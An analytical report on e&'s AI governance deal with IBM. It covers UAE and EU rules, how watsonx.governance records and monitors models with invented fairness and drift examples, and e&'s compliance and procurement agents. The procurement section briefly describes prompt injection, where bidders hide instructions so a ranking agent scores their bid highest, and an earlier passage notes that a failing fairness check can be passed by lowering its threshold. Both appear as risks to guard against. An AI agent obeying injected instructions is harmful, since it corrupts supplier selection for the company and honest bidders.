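# The e&amp; and IBM agreement on AI governance

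## The company and the AI rules it faced in January 2025

e& is a telecommunications and technology group with headquarters in Abu Dhabi. It dominates the telecom market of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and holds stakes in operators in 19 other countries. On 22 January 2025, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, e& and the American technology company IBM announced that e& would use IBM's software and consultants to govern its own artificial intelligence. AI governance here means the rules, roles, records and checks by which an organisation decides which AI systems it may use and keeps watch on them. The UAE had no general AI statute at the time, so no such law obliged e& to take this step. Narrower laws did already reach what its systems did with customers' data and money, and within two weeks the first parts of the European Union's AI Act would apply to its operators in Bulgaria, Hungary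 and Slovakia.

### A telecom group under state control

e& still earns most of its revenue from phone and internet service. Its *Integrated Annual Report 2025* reports revenue of AED 72.9 billion (about $19.9 billion) for 2025, up 23 per cent from the year before, of which AED 67.1 billion came from telecoms. At the time of the IBM announcement, the group had five divisions. e& UAE ran the network in the UAE, and e& international ran the operators abroad. e& life offered consumer services such as the payments app e& money, e& enterprise sold cloud, security and AI services to organisations, and e& capital invested in young technology companies.

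The company says it operates in 38 countries. According to the list in its annual report, it has telecom operations in 20 of them, including the UAE, and offers only digital services in the other 18, from Algeria to Yemen. Its stakes in the operators vary; it owns all of the UAE business, 53 per cent of Maroc Telecom and 28 per cent of Mobily in Saudi Arabia. Head office can impose a rule about AI on the UAE business, but it would have to win over other shareholders to do the same at Mobily.

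The UAE's federal sovereign wealth fund, the Emirates Investment Authority, controls the group. It holds 5,218,052,400 of the 8,696,754,000 shares, or 60 per cent, according to e&'s *Corporate Governance Report 2025*. *UAE's e& scales back global strategy* (Al Sayegh and Maccioni, Reuters, July 2026) gives the same figure and adds that the other 40 per cent trades on the Abu Dhabi exchange. The fund appoints seven of the eleven directors.

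e&'s chairman, Jassem Mohamed Alzaabi, is also vice chairman of the UAE Central Bank, which supervises the group's payments business, and a member of the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. Mansoor Almansoori, who chairs e&'s audit committee, also chairs Core42, an AI infrastructure company that became a partner of the home operator in 2026. e& classes both as independent directors. The Emirati state owns e&, regulates it and writes the country's AI principles, so a check by a state body is less independent than it would be for a privately held operator, though none of this is evidence that regulators treat e& leniently. The group's ties to the state also concerned the European Commission, which in September 2024 attached conditions to e&'s purchase of telecom operators in central and eastern Europe after finding that the UAE had given the group an unlimited state guarantee.

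The group was called Etisalat until 2022, when it adopted "e&" to signal a move beyond telecoms. In October 2026 it went back to "etisalat". In *Goodbye e&; welcome back etisalat*, O'Grady quotes the exchange filing, which presents the old name as fit for "the AI era", but finds the reason for the reversal not entirely clear. A change in strategy is a likely reason. In July, Al Sayegh and Maccioni of Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the plans, that Masood M. Sharif Mahmood, chief executive since April 2026, was unwinding much of the earlier expansion and returning to core telecoms. The group has since sold its Vodafone shares and cut its stake in the ride-hailing and delivery platform Careem from 50.03 per cent to about 37.5 per cent, according to etisalat's *Financial Highlights* (2026). In place of the five divisions, etisalat now describes a strategy with four "business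 engines": telecoms, AI and business solutions, infrastructure, and fintech.

### Governing AI that others have built

e& is mainly a buyer and user of AI. It works with suppliers such as Amazon's cloud business AWS, Huawei, Salesforce and IBM, and puts the results to work inside a phone company. In 2025 its home operator used AI to block spam messages and to predict which small-business customers would fail to pay their bills. At e& money, e& reports, software handled more than 95 per cent of the closures of money-laundering alerts.

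The bad-debt model shows what governance involves. Someone has to own the model and write down its purpose. Someone also has to establish that the company may lawfully use the billing records that feed it, and assess how much harm a wrong prediction could do. An early reminder would be a nuisance, but disconnecting a shop's line could force it to close. Before launch, a reviewer compares the error rates for different kinds of customer. The work continues after launch because a model trained on last year's payment habits can lose accuracy as those habits change, a problem known as drift. Someone must be able to overrule the model, and the company must record its predictions and decide when to retire it. IBM (2025) described the e& project in similar terms, as oversight of each model "from development to decommissioning".

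A laboratory that trains frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, does different safety work. Its researchers test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, whether it deceives the people evaluating it, and whether it pursues goals that nobody intended. If they find a fault, they can retrain the model or hold it back. A telecom company can do almost none of this with a model it rents. It can choose another supplier, limit the data and software the model may touch, have an employee check the output before it reaches the customer, or switch the system off. Any faults the supplier missed therefore remain in the model, and the company's own monitoring will reveal them only if they affect something it measures.

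e& is also a supplier of AI, because e& enterprise sells AI services to other organisations. It therefore has duties to those customers, who in turn cannot examine the inner workings of what they have bought.

### IBM and e& before Davos

IBM was already a supplier. In March 2023 the home operator announced that it would use IBM software to manage buildings, equipment and data centres in support of its environmental goals (e&, 2023). That August IBM published a testimonial, *Etisalat by e&* (2023), in which the operator's technology chief looked forward to using watsonx.ai, IBM's toolkit for building AI applications. The testimonial contains no results.

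e& and IBM also wrote a report together, *MENA's AI advantage*, on AI in the Middle East and North Africa (MENA). A press release about it, reprinted by The BrandBerries as *e& And IBM Study Focuses On MENA's Opportunity To Lead AI Transformation* (2025), is dated 23 January 2025, one day after the governance announcement. Most of the report's data were older. IBM's research institute and the consultancy Oxford Economics had surveyed more than 3,000 chief executives and 2,500 technology chiefs around the world, mainly between December 2023 and April 2024. The regional sample was 149 chief executives and 149 technology chiefs from the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. e& then interviewed six chief executives and policymakers.

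The survey's main finding was that 65 per cent of MENA chief executives were pushing generative AI faster than some of their staff found comfortable, against 61 per cent worldwide. But 149 respondents is a small sample for claims about a whole region. Even if the sample was random, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the four-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

Responsible AI was fourth of the report's five priorities for chief executives, after cloud computing, data architecture and talent. Asked which barriers to generative AI had come to concern them more, the regional executives most often named data privacy (48 per cent) and regulatory compliance (43 per cent). e& and IBM concluded that companies should adopt a responsible AI framework and "implement an AI governance platform" to monitor and audit their systems in real time. IBM sells such a platform,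 and e& had announced the day before that it would deploy it. The survey shows that executives worry about privacy and compliance, but not that a governance platform helps, because nobody asked whether companies with one had fewer problems.

### What Emirati law required

The broadest binding text was Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021 on the Protection of Personal Data, in force since January 2022. It applies to AI that uses personal data. People may object to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious consequences for them, and may ask for a human to review the outcome. A company must also assess the risks before it uses new technology in ways that endanger people's privacy, such as large-scale profiling. The law exempts government entities, but e& may not count as one because it is a listed company with 40 per cent of its shares in other hands.

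The text of the statute e& faced is close to European data protection law. In practice the statute was much weaker in January 2025, and enforcement had barely begun, because the cabinet had not yet issued the executive regulations that were to fill in the detail. Companies have six months to comply once the cabinet issues them, and lawyers were still waiting for them well into 2025.

Telecom rules constrained e& more, since it cannot operate without a licence. Under Federal Decree-Law No. 3 of 2003, the Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority (TDRA) licenses operators, and its consumer protection regulations require them to keep subscriber information confidential and limit its disclosure. The drafters did not have AI in mind, but the rules matter to an operator that wants to pass call or billing records to an outside AI supplier. In the third quarter of 2026 the TDRA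 renewed the home operator's licence for 20 years, to 8 August 2046, so the operator's relationship with the regulator will outlast any particular AI system.

The Central Bank supervises the payments business. Its Consumer Protection Regulation of 2020 and the standards that followed require fair treatment of customers and care with their data. In 2021, financial regulators issued joint guidelines for institutions that adopt "enabling technologies". For AI, the guidelines call for clear accountability, decisions that an auditor can trace, and room for human intervention. They don't have the force of a regulation, but supervised firms have good reason to follow them. A new central bank law, Federal Decree-Law No. 6 of 2025, took effect in September 2025 and extended the bank's authority to technology companies that help others provide financial services.

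The most specific AI rule in the country applied only in the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own civil and commercial law. The zone added Regulation 10 to its data protection rules in September 2023. The regulation requires firms to notify people when autonomous systems process their personal data, and it sets extra conditions for high-risk uses. It binds companies in the zone, so it applies to e& only where a group company operates there, and not to the main telecom business.

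The other AI rules were voluntary. Dubai published AI ethics principles and a self-assessment tool in 2019, and in 2024 the federal government issued a Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence with twelve principles, including safety, privacy, transparency, human oversight and the avoidance of algorithmic bias. Companies face no fine for ignoring the charter, the international AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, or the Dubai AI Seal, a government label for AI companies. "Voluntary" may be slightly misleading for e&, however, because its majority owner is the government that wrote the charter's principles. e& therefore had more reason than a foreign-owned competitor to show that it followed them.

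### Why a European law matters in Abu Dhabi

e& controls operators in Bulgaria, Hungary, Slovakia and Serbia through e& PPF Telecom, in which it holds half the economic interest plus one share. All of these countries except Serbia are EU members, so the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies directly to the operators there. A company outside the EU also comes under the Act if it places an AI system on the EU market, or if people in the EU use the output of a system it provides or operates. If engineers in Abu Dhabi built a customer-service model and the Hungarian operator used its answers, both the developer and the operator could have obligations.

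Those obligations depend on how the AI is used. The Act bans a few practices, such as manipulation that causes significant harm, and those bans took effect on 2 February 2025, eleven days after the Davos announcement. Almost no requirements apply to a spam filter. The heavy duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A phone company can easily have some of these, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores the creditworthiness of customers who want to pay for a handset in instalments, or serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure. A company that uses such a system must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it performs and keep its logs for at least six months. Companies buy governance software for this kind of work, which is mostly record-keeping.

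In January 2025 e& had reason to expect most of the high-risk duties to apply from August 2026. The EU has since delayed them through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring or recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will probably still matter to e& after the delay, since one of the people who spoke to Al Sayegh and Maccioni expected the group to keep control of e& PPF Telecom even as it sells other assets.

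The fines could also be larger than the size of the three operators suggests. Breaching the high-risk duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If a regulator counted the whole group's revenue for 2025, 3 per cent would be about AED 2.2 billion. When discussing AI regulation in that year's annual report, Alzaabi, the chairman, named the EU AI Act but no Emirati law. In the Davos announcement, IBM promised help with "compliance requirements" and "regulatory standards" but did not identify any.

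## The January 2025 agreement and how the IBM software works

The headline of IBM's 22 January 2025 press release describes e& and IBM as launching a governance platform, but the text is mostly in the future tense. e& would deploy watsonx.governance, IBM's software for registering AI systems, assessing their risks, recording approvals and monitoring them in use. The deployment would cover both generative AI and older kinds of predictive model.

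### What e& and IBM announced

IBM Consulting, the company's advisory arm, was to do much of the work. Its consultants would design a governance framework for e&, define the workflows and performance indicators, and move e&'s existing AI models onto the platform. To speed this up, they would use IBM Consulting Advantage, an AI-powered tool that helps with market research, design patterns and training material. The two companies wanted to catch bias and drift early, keep e& within the rules, trace every model through a central inventory, and track the return on e&'s AI spending. Tracking returns has little to do with safety, but the same inventory can serve both purposes.

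Dena Almansoori, chief AI and data officer at e&, said the collaboration "ensures transparency, explainability and efficiency across our AI operations". Shukri Eid, IBM's general manager for the Gulf, Levant and Pakistan, said the companies were "reducing risks associated with AI". Both spoke in the present tense, although consultants still had to design the system.

The release doesn't give a price, a timetable or the number of models. It also doesn't identify the laws e& had to meet, the companies in the group that would use the platform, or who at e& could order a system switched off. Without a starting count of models or a deadline, an outsider can't tell later whether e& finished the job.

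Trade reporters did not fill these gaps, and all their coverage relies on the companies' own account. The Telecoms.com article *e& and IBM launch AI governance platform* (2025) repeats the release with some irony ("we're told") and adds only that e& had recently signed a non-binding agreement with Nokia Bell Labs on industrial AI. The writer presumed, without citing a source, that the new platform would oversee such projects. DBTA's *e& Collaborates with IBM to Launch End-to-End AI Governance Platform* follows the release almost word for word. Verdict also restated the release, but changed IBM's "multi-model", which means covering many models, to "multi-modal", a term for AI that handles several kinds of data, such as text and images.

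### Registering and approving a use case

According to IBM, the software combines three of its products: OpenScale, which monitors models; AI Factsheets, which keeps records about them; and the parts of OpenPages that deal with model risk. It comes with ready-made workflows that customers can change, so the steps at e& may differ from the standard ones.

Suppose a phone company wants a model to decide which customers may pay for a handset in monthly instalments. An employee first creates an AI use case, the inventory entry for one business purpose. IBM's *Creating use cases with Governance console* describes how the employee enters a name, a purpose and an owner, and selects the departments that must review the request. Linking the use case to applicable laws is optional. IBM's *Creating and managing AI use cases* describes a simpler form in which the risk level is optional. Staff set it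 by hand under the company's own policy, and IBM suggests "High" for a model that processes sensitive personal data.

The employee then answers a questionnaire about risks. The software compares the answers with IBM's AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue of risks, and lists those that seem to apply. IBM's examples are biased data and training data of uncertain origin for a model itself, and invented answers for a model in a particular use. A second questionnaire helps place the use case in one of four categories under the EU AI Act: prohibited, high, limited or minimal risk. The category depends on the employee's answers. If the employee describes the instalment model as a sales tool and leaves out the credit check, the software may put it in too low a category, and the error will remain unless a reviewer who knows the product notices it.

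The software then passes the request to the people who make each decision. An approver looks at it first, then every selected department must complete its review before the use case can go ahead. The owner of each risk judges how likely it is and plans how to reduce it. Once that assessment is complete, the software marks the risk as approved. According to IBM's *watsonx.governance Model Risk Governance (MRG) workflows*, the standard process then takes the use case through development and validation to an AI committee, which approves its release. A general-purpose model from an outside supplier also needs legal, ethics and finance approval.

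The standard permissions separate some of these roles. In IBM's *Solution components in Governance console*, the template for developers and model owners does not let them edit review records, and the template for validators does not let them delete anything. Developers and model owners therefore cannot write reviews of their own models, provided the company keeps those permissions and gives the validator role to other people.

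Once staff have linked a model to the use case, the software collects much of the record automatically. The factsheet shows how the model was developed, what data it uses and what stage it has reached, and staff can export this as a report. If an auditor asks a year later why the company let the model refuse customers, the names, dates and test results will at least be in one place.

### Systems missing from the inventory

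According to IBM's *Governing assets with watsonx.governance*, AI Factsheets collects information only about models and prompts "you explicitly track". If a marketing team connects a chatbot to customer records without telling anyone, the chatbot will not appear in the inventory, and no questionnaire, test or alert will apply to it. A full dashboard can therefore mislead a board, because it shows only how well the company governs declared systems. The undeclared ones may well be riskier, since nobody has reviewed them.

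IBM acknowledges the problem and sells products to deal with it. Its inventory has a "Discovered AI" section where a company can keep such systems until it brings them under control, but a person or a tool has to find them first. In June 2025, five months after the Davos announcement, IBM (2025) said that its security product Guardium AI Security could detect new AI uses in cloud services, code repositories and embedded systems, and start a governance workflow for each one. The June announcement also lists e& among IBM Consulting's clients for AI strategy and governance, but this does not show that e& bought Guardium.

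IBM now goes further, advertising "shadow AI detection", the discovery of AI that staff use without approval, as part of watsonx.governance itself. *The Governance Gap* (2026), an analyst paper by Futurum that promotes IBM's product, reports that the discovery tool covered only the Amazon and Microsoft clouds at launch, with others to follow later in the year. Futurum discloses that it sells research and consulting to companies it mentions in the paper, so its account of this limit is more credible than its praise. In October, IBM announced in *IBM watsonx Orchestrate advances enterprise AI agent management with new capabilities* (Livingston, 2026) that Orchestrate, its product for building and running AI agents, could also discover agents across different platforms.

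These are a vendor's claims about its own products, and none comes with a figure for how many hidden systems the tools miss. That figure would be hard to produce because it requires a complete list of a company's AI to compare the results with. Some uses are also hard to detect by scanning a company's cloud accounts, such as the AI features inside commercial software and the models employees bring in themselves, both of which Futurum mentions.

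### A fairness check on phone instalments

Before the instalment model goes live, validators test whether it treats groups of customers differently. They can use the disparate impact ratio, which is the rate of favourable outcomes in the group that may be at a disadvantage divided by the rate in a comparison group. IBM calls these the "monitored" and "reference" groups.

In an invented example, the model approves instalment plans for 600 of 1,000 applicants in the reference group and 420 of 1,000 in the monitored group.

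Disparate impact ratio = approval rate in the monitored group ÷ approval rate in the reference group

= (420 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (600 ÷ 1,000) = 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70

IBM's *Applying fairness testing to AutoAI experiments* gives 0.80 as the typical threshold and treats a lower ratio as a sign of bias. The instalment model falls below that threshold. With the reference group unchanged, it would need to approve 480 people in the monitored group, 60 more than it did, to reach 0.80. IBM also counts a ratio above 1.25 as bias, because the monitored group then has the advantage.

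The customer chooses the threshold, however. If the phone company had set it at 0.65, the same model would have passed. The customer also chooses the groups, and a company that compares only men with women won't learn how the model treats different nationalities. AutoAI, IBM's tool for building models automatically, can look for sensitive attributes, but only when the data are in English. Its list includes citizenship status, religion and language but not nationality. In the UAE, where most residents are foreign nationals, staff would be wise to add nationality by hand.

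According to IBM's *Calculating fairness*, the software automatically repeats the check every hour after launch on the most recent decisions, and the customer sets how many decisions to include. The software also copies each application, changes only the applicant's group, and submits the copy to the model to see whether the answer changes.

This second method can give a very different result. Suppose the instalment model ignores which group an applicant belongs to. If the software relabels the 1,000 monitored applicants as members of the reference group, the model will still approve 420 of them. If it relabels the 1,000 reference applicants as monitored, the model will still approve 600. With originals and copies together, each group has 1,020 approvals out of 2,000. The model appears perfectly fair because its ratio is now 1.00, compared with 0.70 on the real applications.

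Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The ratio of 0.70 shows that far fewer people in the monitored group get a phone on instalments. The ratio of 1.00 shows that the model does not use the group label to refuse them. It may be refusing them because of lower incomes, or because of something that stands in for the group, such as a postcode. IBM's *Fairness evaluations* describes a further test for this indirect bias. The customer supplies an attribute that the model never saw, and the software looks for inputs associated with it. IBM's example is the occupation "student", which suggests that an applicant is young. The company itself has to decide whether a gap that comes from income is acceptable, and be able to defend its decision, because no ratio can settle that.

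### Drift and late outcomes

To detect drift, the software builds a baseline from the training data and compares new applications with it. In another invented example, the instalment model was right for 90 per cent of applicants in training. A year later the company starts selling to many newly arrived workers with short credit histories, and the software estimates that accuracy has fallen to 82 per cent. A warning appears if the company has set its alert at a 5 per cent fall, the lowest setting IBM allows in one version of the check, but not if it has set the alert at 10 per cent. IBM's *Configuring drift v2 evaluations*, which covers a newer version, also requires the customer to set a threshold for each measure.

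The 82 per cent is an estimate. To measure accuracy properly, the company must supply what IBM's *Evaluating AI models* calls feedback data, meaning past cases with known outcomes. For instalment plans those outcomes can arrive late, because a customer who signs a two-year contract may stop paying in the twentieth month. If the model refuses a customer who would have paid every bill, the company will probably never find out, because that customer never got a plan. Its records will therefore leave out wrongful refusals, which are the errors a fairness reviewer would most want to count.

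The fairness and drift checks do not need known outcomes, but the customer has to keep sending the model's inputs and outputs to the software. If a supplier runs the model inside its own product and does not share the logs, the customer can register the system and assess its risks, but cannot run these checks.

### Checks on generated text

A chatbot that answers billing questions does not approve or refuse anyone, so it has no approval rate to compare. According to IBM's *Evaluation metrics*, the fairness measures for generative AI in live use apply only to text classification, such as sorting complaints into "urgent" and "not urgent". For free text, the software can instead score whether an answer is relevant to the question, whether the source documents support it (IBM calls this "faithfulness"), and whether it contains personal data or hateful, abusive or profane language. It can also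 check for drift, such as when customers' messages no longer resemble the baseline.

A faithful answer can still be wrong, because faithfulness measures only whether the source document supports the answer. If the chatbot quotes a roaming price from last year's price list, the answer can score well even though the customer gets the wrong price, so someone has to keep the documents up to date.

Another approach is to compare the chatbot's answers with reference answers that people have written. This works for a fixed set of test questions but is much harder for live conversations, where nobody has written the right answer in advance. When IBM extended its checks to chat prompts in December 2025, it left out measures of this kind, according to IBM's *What's new for watsonx as a Service*. That month it also added more filters that use Granite Guardian, an IBM language model, to judge whether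 text is relevant and faithful to its sources. A second model can check far more conversations than an employee could, but it makes mistakes too. A company that relies on one should have staff read a sample of conversations, including some that the filter passed.

### From alert to retirement

When a score crosses its threshold, the software records a breach and shows an alert on a dashboard. A few corrections can then be automatic. Filters can screen a chatbot's text, and for some predictive models IBM offers "active debiasing", which adjusts results as the model produces them. In most cases a person has to find the cause and decide what to do. For the instalment model, the owner might retrain it on newer data, remove the postcode from its inputs or send every refusal to an employee. IBM's standard workflow treats any of these as a change request, which someone must approve or reject after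 judging its significance. Staff can also formally challenge a model, though the challenge may not lead to any change.

The owner can more easily change the threshold. For a model that falls below its thresholds, IBM recommends the status "Under revision" and advises customers to update the thresholds "if appropriate based on regulation change or revised expectations". An update can be legitimate, because a company may have set the first threshold with little evidence. But the phone company could also make its failing ratio of 0.70 pass by lowering the threshold to 0.65. An auditor should therefore ask for the latest score and the history of each threshold, including who changed it.

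If the model still falls short, IBM advises decommissioning it. Staff take it out of service through a separate workflow and delete it from the project, and the use case keeps a greyed-out entry marked "Deleted". Managers must decide who has the authority to start this workflow and whether that person can overrule the department that earns money from the model. The January 2025 release does not cover either decision for e&.

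IBM also hasn't shown that companies catch more faults this way. *Accelerating innovation through centralized AI governance*, IBM's case study of an internal programme that uses watsonx.governance with other IBM products, mainly reports results about speed. IBM estimates that over eight months it cut the time to process requests to use data by 58 per cent for other companies' data and by 62 per cent for its own. The case study doesn't report how many biased decisions were corrected or how many faulty models were withdrawn. IBM's product page also advertises a 50 per cent reduction in internal audit fees, but a company could save that money either because its records are in better order or because its auditors are checking less.

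## What the company reported after the launch, and its move to AI agents

By the end of 2025, e& was using the IBM platform, but not everywhere in the group. In its 2025 annual report, e& said it had deployed an "AI Governance Platform" and had become the first in the region to launch a unified one with IBM, but its plans for 2026 include fully deploying the platform across all business units. The plan is better evidence of how far the rollout had progressed than the claim to be first, because a company has little reason to understate its progress. In January 2026, IBM (2026) also described watsonx.governance as "already in use at e&". Neither company named the businesses using it.

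### Who approves AI at e&

e& started on its rules before the IBM deal. In 2024 it held more than 50 workshops to develop a first version of its Responsible AI Framework. In 2025 it revised the framework and cut its principles from eight to six: fairness, transparency, explainability, robustness, data privacy and "outcome safety", by which e& means preventing harmful decisions.

The process e& describes is close to IBM's standard one. e&'s AI Governance and Steering Committee has members from IT, legal, cybersecurity, finance and the business side. It approves or rejects each use case, and the business unit that proposed the use case remains responsible for it. e& gave the committee formal authority only in 2025, so until then it may have been able to advise but not to stop a project.

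The group's data protection team sits on the committee and assesses the privacy and explainability risks of every AI use case that e& develops, deploys or "hires". Covering hired systems matters because e& buys much of its AI, and a review of in-house models alone would miss many of the systems its customers encounter.

Harrison Lung, the chief strategy officer, is responsible for AI risk. He also oversees AI and data at a company whose stated mission is to "infuse AI into every facet of e&", so he has to both spread AI quickly and control its risks. For personal data, e& makes the chief legal and compliance officer responsible for the risk instead. Assigning a risk to the person best placed to act on it can make sense, but then someone else must be able to refuse a project. The committee could do that, though e& does not name the committee's chair.

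The board's role is harder to determine. Alzaabi, the chairman, wrote that the board "remains actively engaged in overseeing AI governance". In its chapter on responsible AI, e& says that oversight begins at board level, where "executive leadership" endorses the AI strategy and reviews progress through annual reporting. But no executives sit on the board, according to e&'s corporate governance report, so it is unclear whether directors or executives carry out this review. As evidence of the board's commitment, e& cites the Dubai AI Seal, partnerships with technology suppliers and staff training. It does not mention any risk the directors examined or any project they rejected.

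AI problems could still reach the board through ordinary risk reporting. The board has no committee dedicated to AI, but its Risk Committee, which met four times in 2025, compares the group's exposures with the level of risk the company has agreed to accept. That year e& adopted a separate statement of the level of risk it accepts in AI governance. It does not publish the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how serious a failure must be before the board hears of it.

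e& also reports that "independent audit checks" support the platform. The phrase may suggest an outside auditor, but elsewhere in the annual report Alzaabi uses "independent assurance" for the work of the company's own internal audit department. Internal auditors can be tough, and at e& they report every quarter to the Audit Committee on how managers are dealing with open recommendations. They are still employees, however, and e& doesn't describe what they checked on the AI platform or what they found.

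### How many AI systems e& has

The responsible AI chapter contains few figures about governance itself. e& reports that its AI Risk Atlas tracks more than 100 risks, which is probably the number of entries in IBM's catalogue rather than the number of problems found at e&. The company also reports training 11,000 employees in responsible AI. It gives no matching total for its workforce, and the figure of 3,580 employees it mentions elsewhere must cover fewer companies. The chapter doesn't include the number of use cases the committee received, approved or rejected, or the number of incidents. e& keeps its detailed assessment procedures internal but lets regulators see them on request, so regulators may know considerably more than the public.

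Other parts of the annual report suggest that the inventory should be large. e& Egypt alone had close to 350 AI models in production, and 882 employees built 835 models in a programme called Citizen X. Some of the employees' models may be exercises that nobody uses, and the two figures may overlap, but together they suggest that e& has hundreds of models, perhaps more than a thousand. e& does not report how many are on the platform. The Egyptian models may not be on it yet, because e& had only begun "readiness programmes" to bring its operators abroad into line with the group's AI objectives. The employees' models could be missing too.

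Large companies can publish such a number. According to IBM, Infosys, an Indian IT services company, reports more than 2,700 AI use cases. Readers can't tell from this figure how many of those use cases failed a review, and both IBM and Infosys have a commercial interest in a large total. But it gives outsiders a starting count, which e& has never published.

e& does publish unflattering counts in other areas. It received 411,752 customer complaints in 2023, 389,387 in 2024 and 371,476 in 2025. These counts let a reader check the company's own summary, which puts the fall from 2024 to 2025 at 10 per cent. The fall was in fact 4.6 per cent, and 10 per cent is roughly the fall since 2023. For greenhouse gases e& went further and had an outside firm check part of its emissions data for the first time. It plans to extend such checks to other sustainability measures in 2026. Because responsible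 AI is a chapter of the same sustainability report, e& could include a count of governed AI systems among them.

### Billing questions and field photographs

The AI system that e& describes in most detail is its "Agentic Billing Super Advisor", which answers customers' questions about their bills on WhatsApp. It consists of seven AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps and can act in other software. e& reports that the advisor reached 115,000 customers and that 97.5 per cent of conversations were successful.

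e& does not define success. A conversation might count as successful because the customer got the right answer, or because the customer stopped asking. If each of the 115,000 customers had one conversation, the remaining 2.5 per cent would be about 2,900 people. Most billing mistakes are fairly easy to put right, though, because customers can see their own bills and complain.

Another system examines more than 50,000 photographs a month from technicians who install fibre connections. e& credits it with preventing more than 3,000 faults. The company doesn't say how many faults the system missed or how many good installations it flagged as faulty. Here too an error usually does little harm, since a missed fault means a poor connection and another visit.

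### Closing money-laundering alerts

Errors can be far more serious at e& money, the group's payments business. Its monitoring software raises an alert when a payment looks suspicious, for example when a customer who normally sends small sums to relatives makes large transfers to strangers. Someone then has to close the alert as harmless or pass it on for investigation, which may end in a report to the authorities. e& reports that AI completed more than 95 per cent of alert closures in 2025.

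Automation makes sense here because most alerts of this kind turn out to be harmless. An employee loses some time if the software leaves a harmless alert open, but if it closes a suspicious one, the laundering may continue and perhaps nobody will look at the case again. Suppose e& money closed 10,000 alerts in a year and AI handled 9,500 of them. If 1 per cent of the AI's closures were wrong, it would have closed 95 suspicious cases by mistake. e& publishes neither the number of alerts nor the error rate, so readers can't calculate the real figure.

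e& also does not make clear what kind of software closes the alerts, describing the closures as "completed by AI" in one place and "automated" in another. "Automated" could also describe a set of fixed rules, such as closing any alert on a transfer below a certain amount. An auditor can check fixed rules by reading them, but would need to test a model that has learned from past cases. In either case, e& money should have investigators re-examine a random sample of closed alerts without knowing what the software decided. Dowidar, then chief executive, wrote that e& was embedding AI "with governance and human oversight built in", but e& does not describe such a check in its account of e& money or in the responsible AI chapter.

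The most detailed governance evidence for e& money concerns data protection. Over 12 months the company introduced a framework based on a line-by-line review of the Central Bank's rules. Internal auditors approved it, and e& money then submitted it to the Central Bank for approval. This is serious work, but the framework covers how the company handles personal data, not whether it closes the right alerts. e& also cites the share of employees who finished their data protection training as a sign that the controls work, but that figure measures only course completion.

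The Central Bank may well have seen error rates for the alerts, so the lack of public figures does not show that the controls are weak. But errors matter more as the business grows. The value of international transfers through e& money rose 2.8-fold in 2025, and the company plans to explore small loans, which would require it to judge who can repay.

### Agents that answer compliance questions

On 19 January 2026, again at Davos, e& and IBM announced a project that uses AI agents for compliance work. IBM's engineers built the agents on watsonx Orchestrate and connected them to OpenPages, IBM's software for managing a company's risks, controls and legal obligations. e& already had OpenPages and IBM's chatbot software, watsonx Assistant. The agents were meant to help employees and auditors find and interpret the rules that apply to them.

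In a hypothetical example, an employee asks whether an outside contractor may see customers' billing records. Orchestrate passes the question to a suitable agent, which looks up the relevant policies and legal obligations in OpenPages. A language model then drafts an answer that cites the rules it relies on, and the employee decides what to do. IBM promised "reasoning and action" beyond such answers but gave no example of an action an agent had taken.

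In its announcement, IBM describes a proof of concept, a short trial build, which it completed within eight weeks with e& and the technology company Gulf Business Machines. The opening lines make the project sound finished, with agents "embedded into mission-critical governance and compliance systems across e&". But Ana Paula Assis, who heads IBM's business in Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia Pacific, said the trial "intends to demonstrate" how such agents can be designed and validated. The announcement has no figures for accuracy, users or time saved.

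The annual report also suggests that the work was at an early stage. In it, e& describes a pilot "Risk Chatbot", possibly a related project, that gives staff easier access to risk policies. The company also planned to evaluate in 2026 whether to build or buy a platform for coordinating agents. Orchestrate is such a platform, so e& had apparently not yet chosen it for the whole group.

Using AI for compliance work is different from governing AI. With watsonx.governance, a company decides whether it should use a model and checks whether the model still works. The compliance agents answer questions about any rule, including rules on bribery or data protection that have nothing to do with AI. They are also a new AI use case that someone has to register, test and monitor. IBM wrote that the project "aligns natively" with watsonx.governance, which means only that the products fit together. Under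 e&'s own rules, the steering committee should have reviewed the agents, but neither company has published the result of a review.

Dowidar hoped the agents would bring "consistent policy interpretation". Employees who ask different lawyers may get different answers, and a shared system could prevent that. But if the system misreads a rule, everyone who asks will get the same wrong answer. Auditors were to use the agents too, and an auditor who asks the same question as an employee may get the same wrong answer and conclude that the employee did nothing wrong. Auditors therefore need to check important answers against the text of the rule.

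### Agents that rank suppliers' bids

e& has also brought agents into procurement, where they come closer to making decisions. e& describes six of them. They draft and check contracts, answer questions about past purchases, find and register suppliers, prepare tender documents, check purchase orders, and score and rank bids by price, quality, delivery and sustainability. In one place e& writes that it has deployed all six and in another that it is still "implementing" them. By October 2026 the group was using agents to evaluate procurement contracts.

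The reported benefits are mainly time savings. Registering a supplier takes minutes instead of hours or days, and preparing a tender takes up to 70 per cent less time. e& does not report how often the agent's ranking of bids matched that of experienced buyers, or who can overrule it.

Bids pose a risk that technicians' photographs do not, because bidders want to win and could hide instructions in their documents. The agent might obey, for example, an order to give a bid the highest score. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and e& lists it as an active threat in its risk chapter. Staff from AI governance and IT security worked on the agents from the start, which should help. e& could also ask buyers to score some bids before they see the agent's ranking.

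### New management

Some of the people behind the IBM work have changed. Dowidar spoke for e& at the January 2026 announcement, and news of his departure came the following month. His successor, Mahmood, had run the home operator. The annual report still listed Lung as in charge of AI and data. Its profiles of senior managers do not include Dena Almansoori, who spoke for the project in January 2025. They also omit the chief legal and compliance officer, so her absence does not show that she had left.

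As chief executive, Mahmood takes over a system of risk committees that e& designed for its old structure. The chief executive chairs the group's committee, and below that committee, each of the five divisions has its own committee or board. Since etisalat now organises its strategy around four "business engines", the new management will have to decide which committee is responsible for each AI system.

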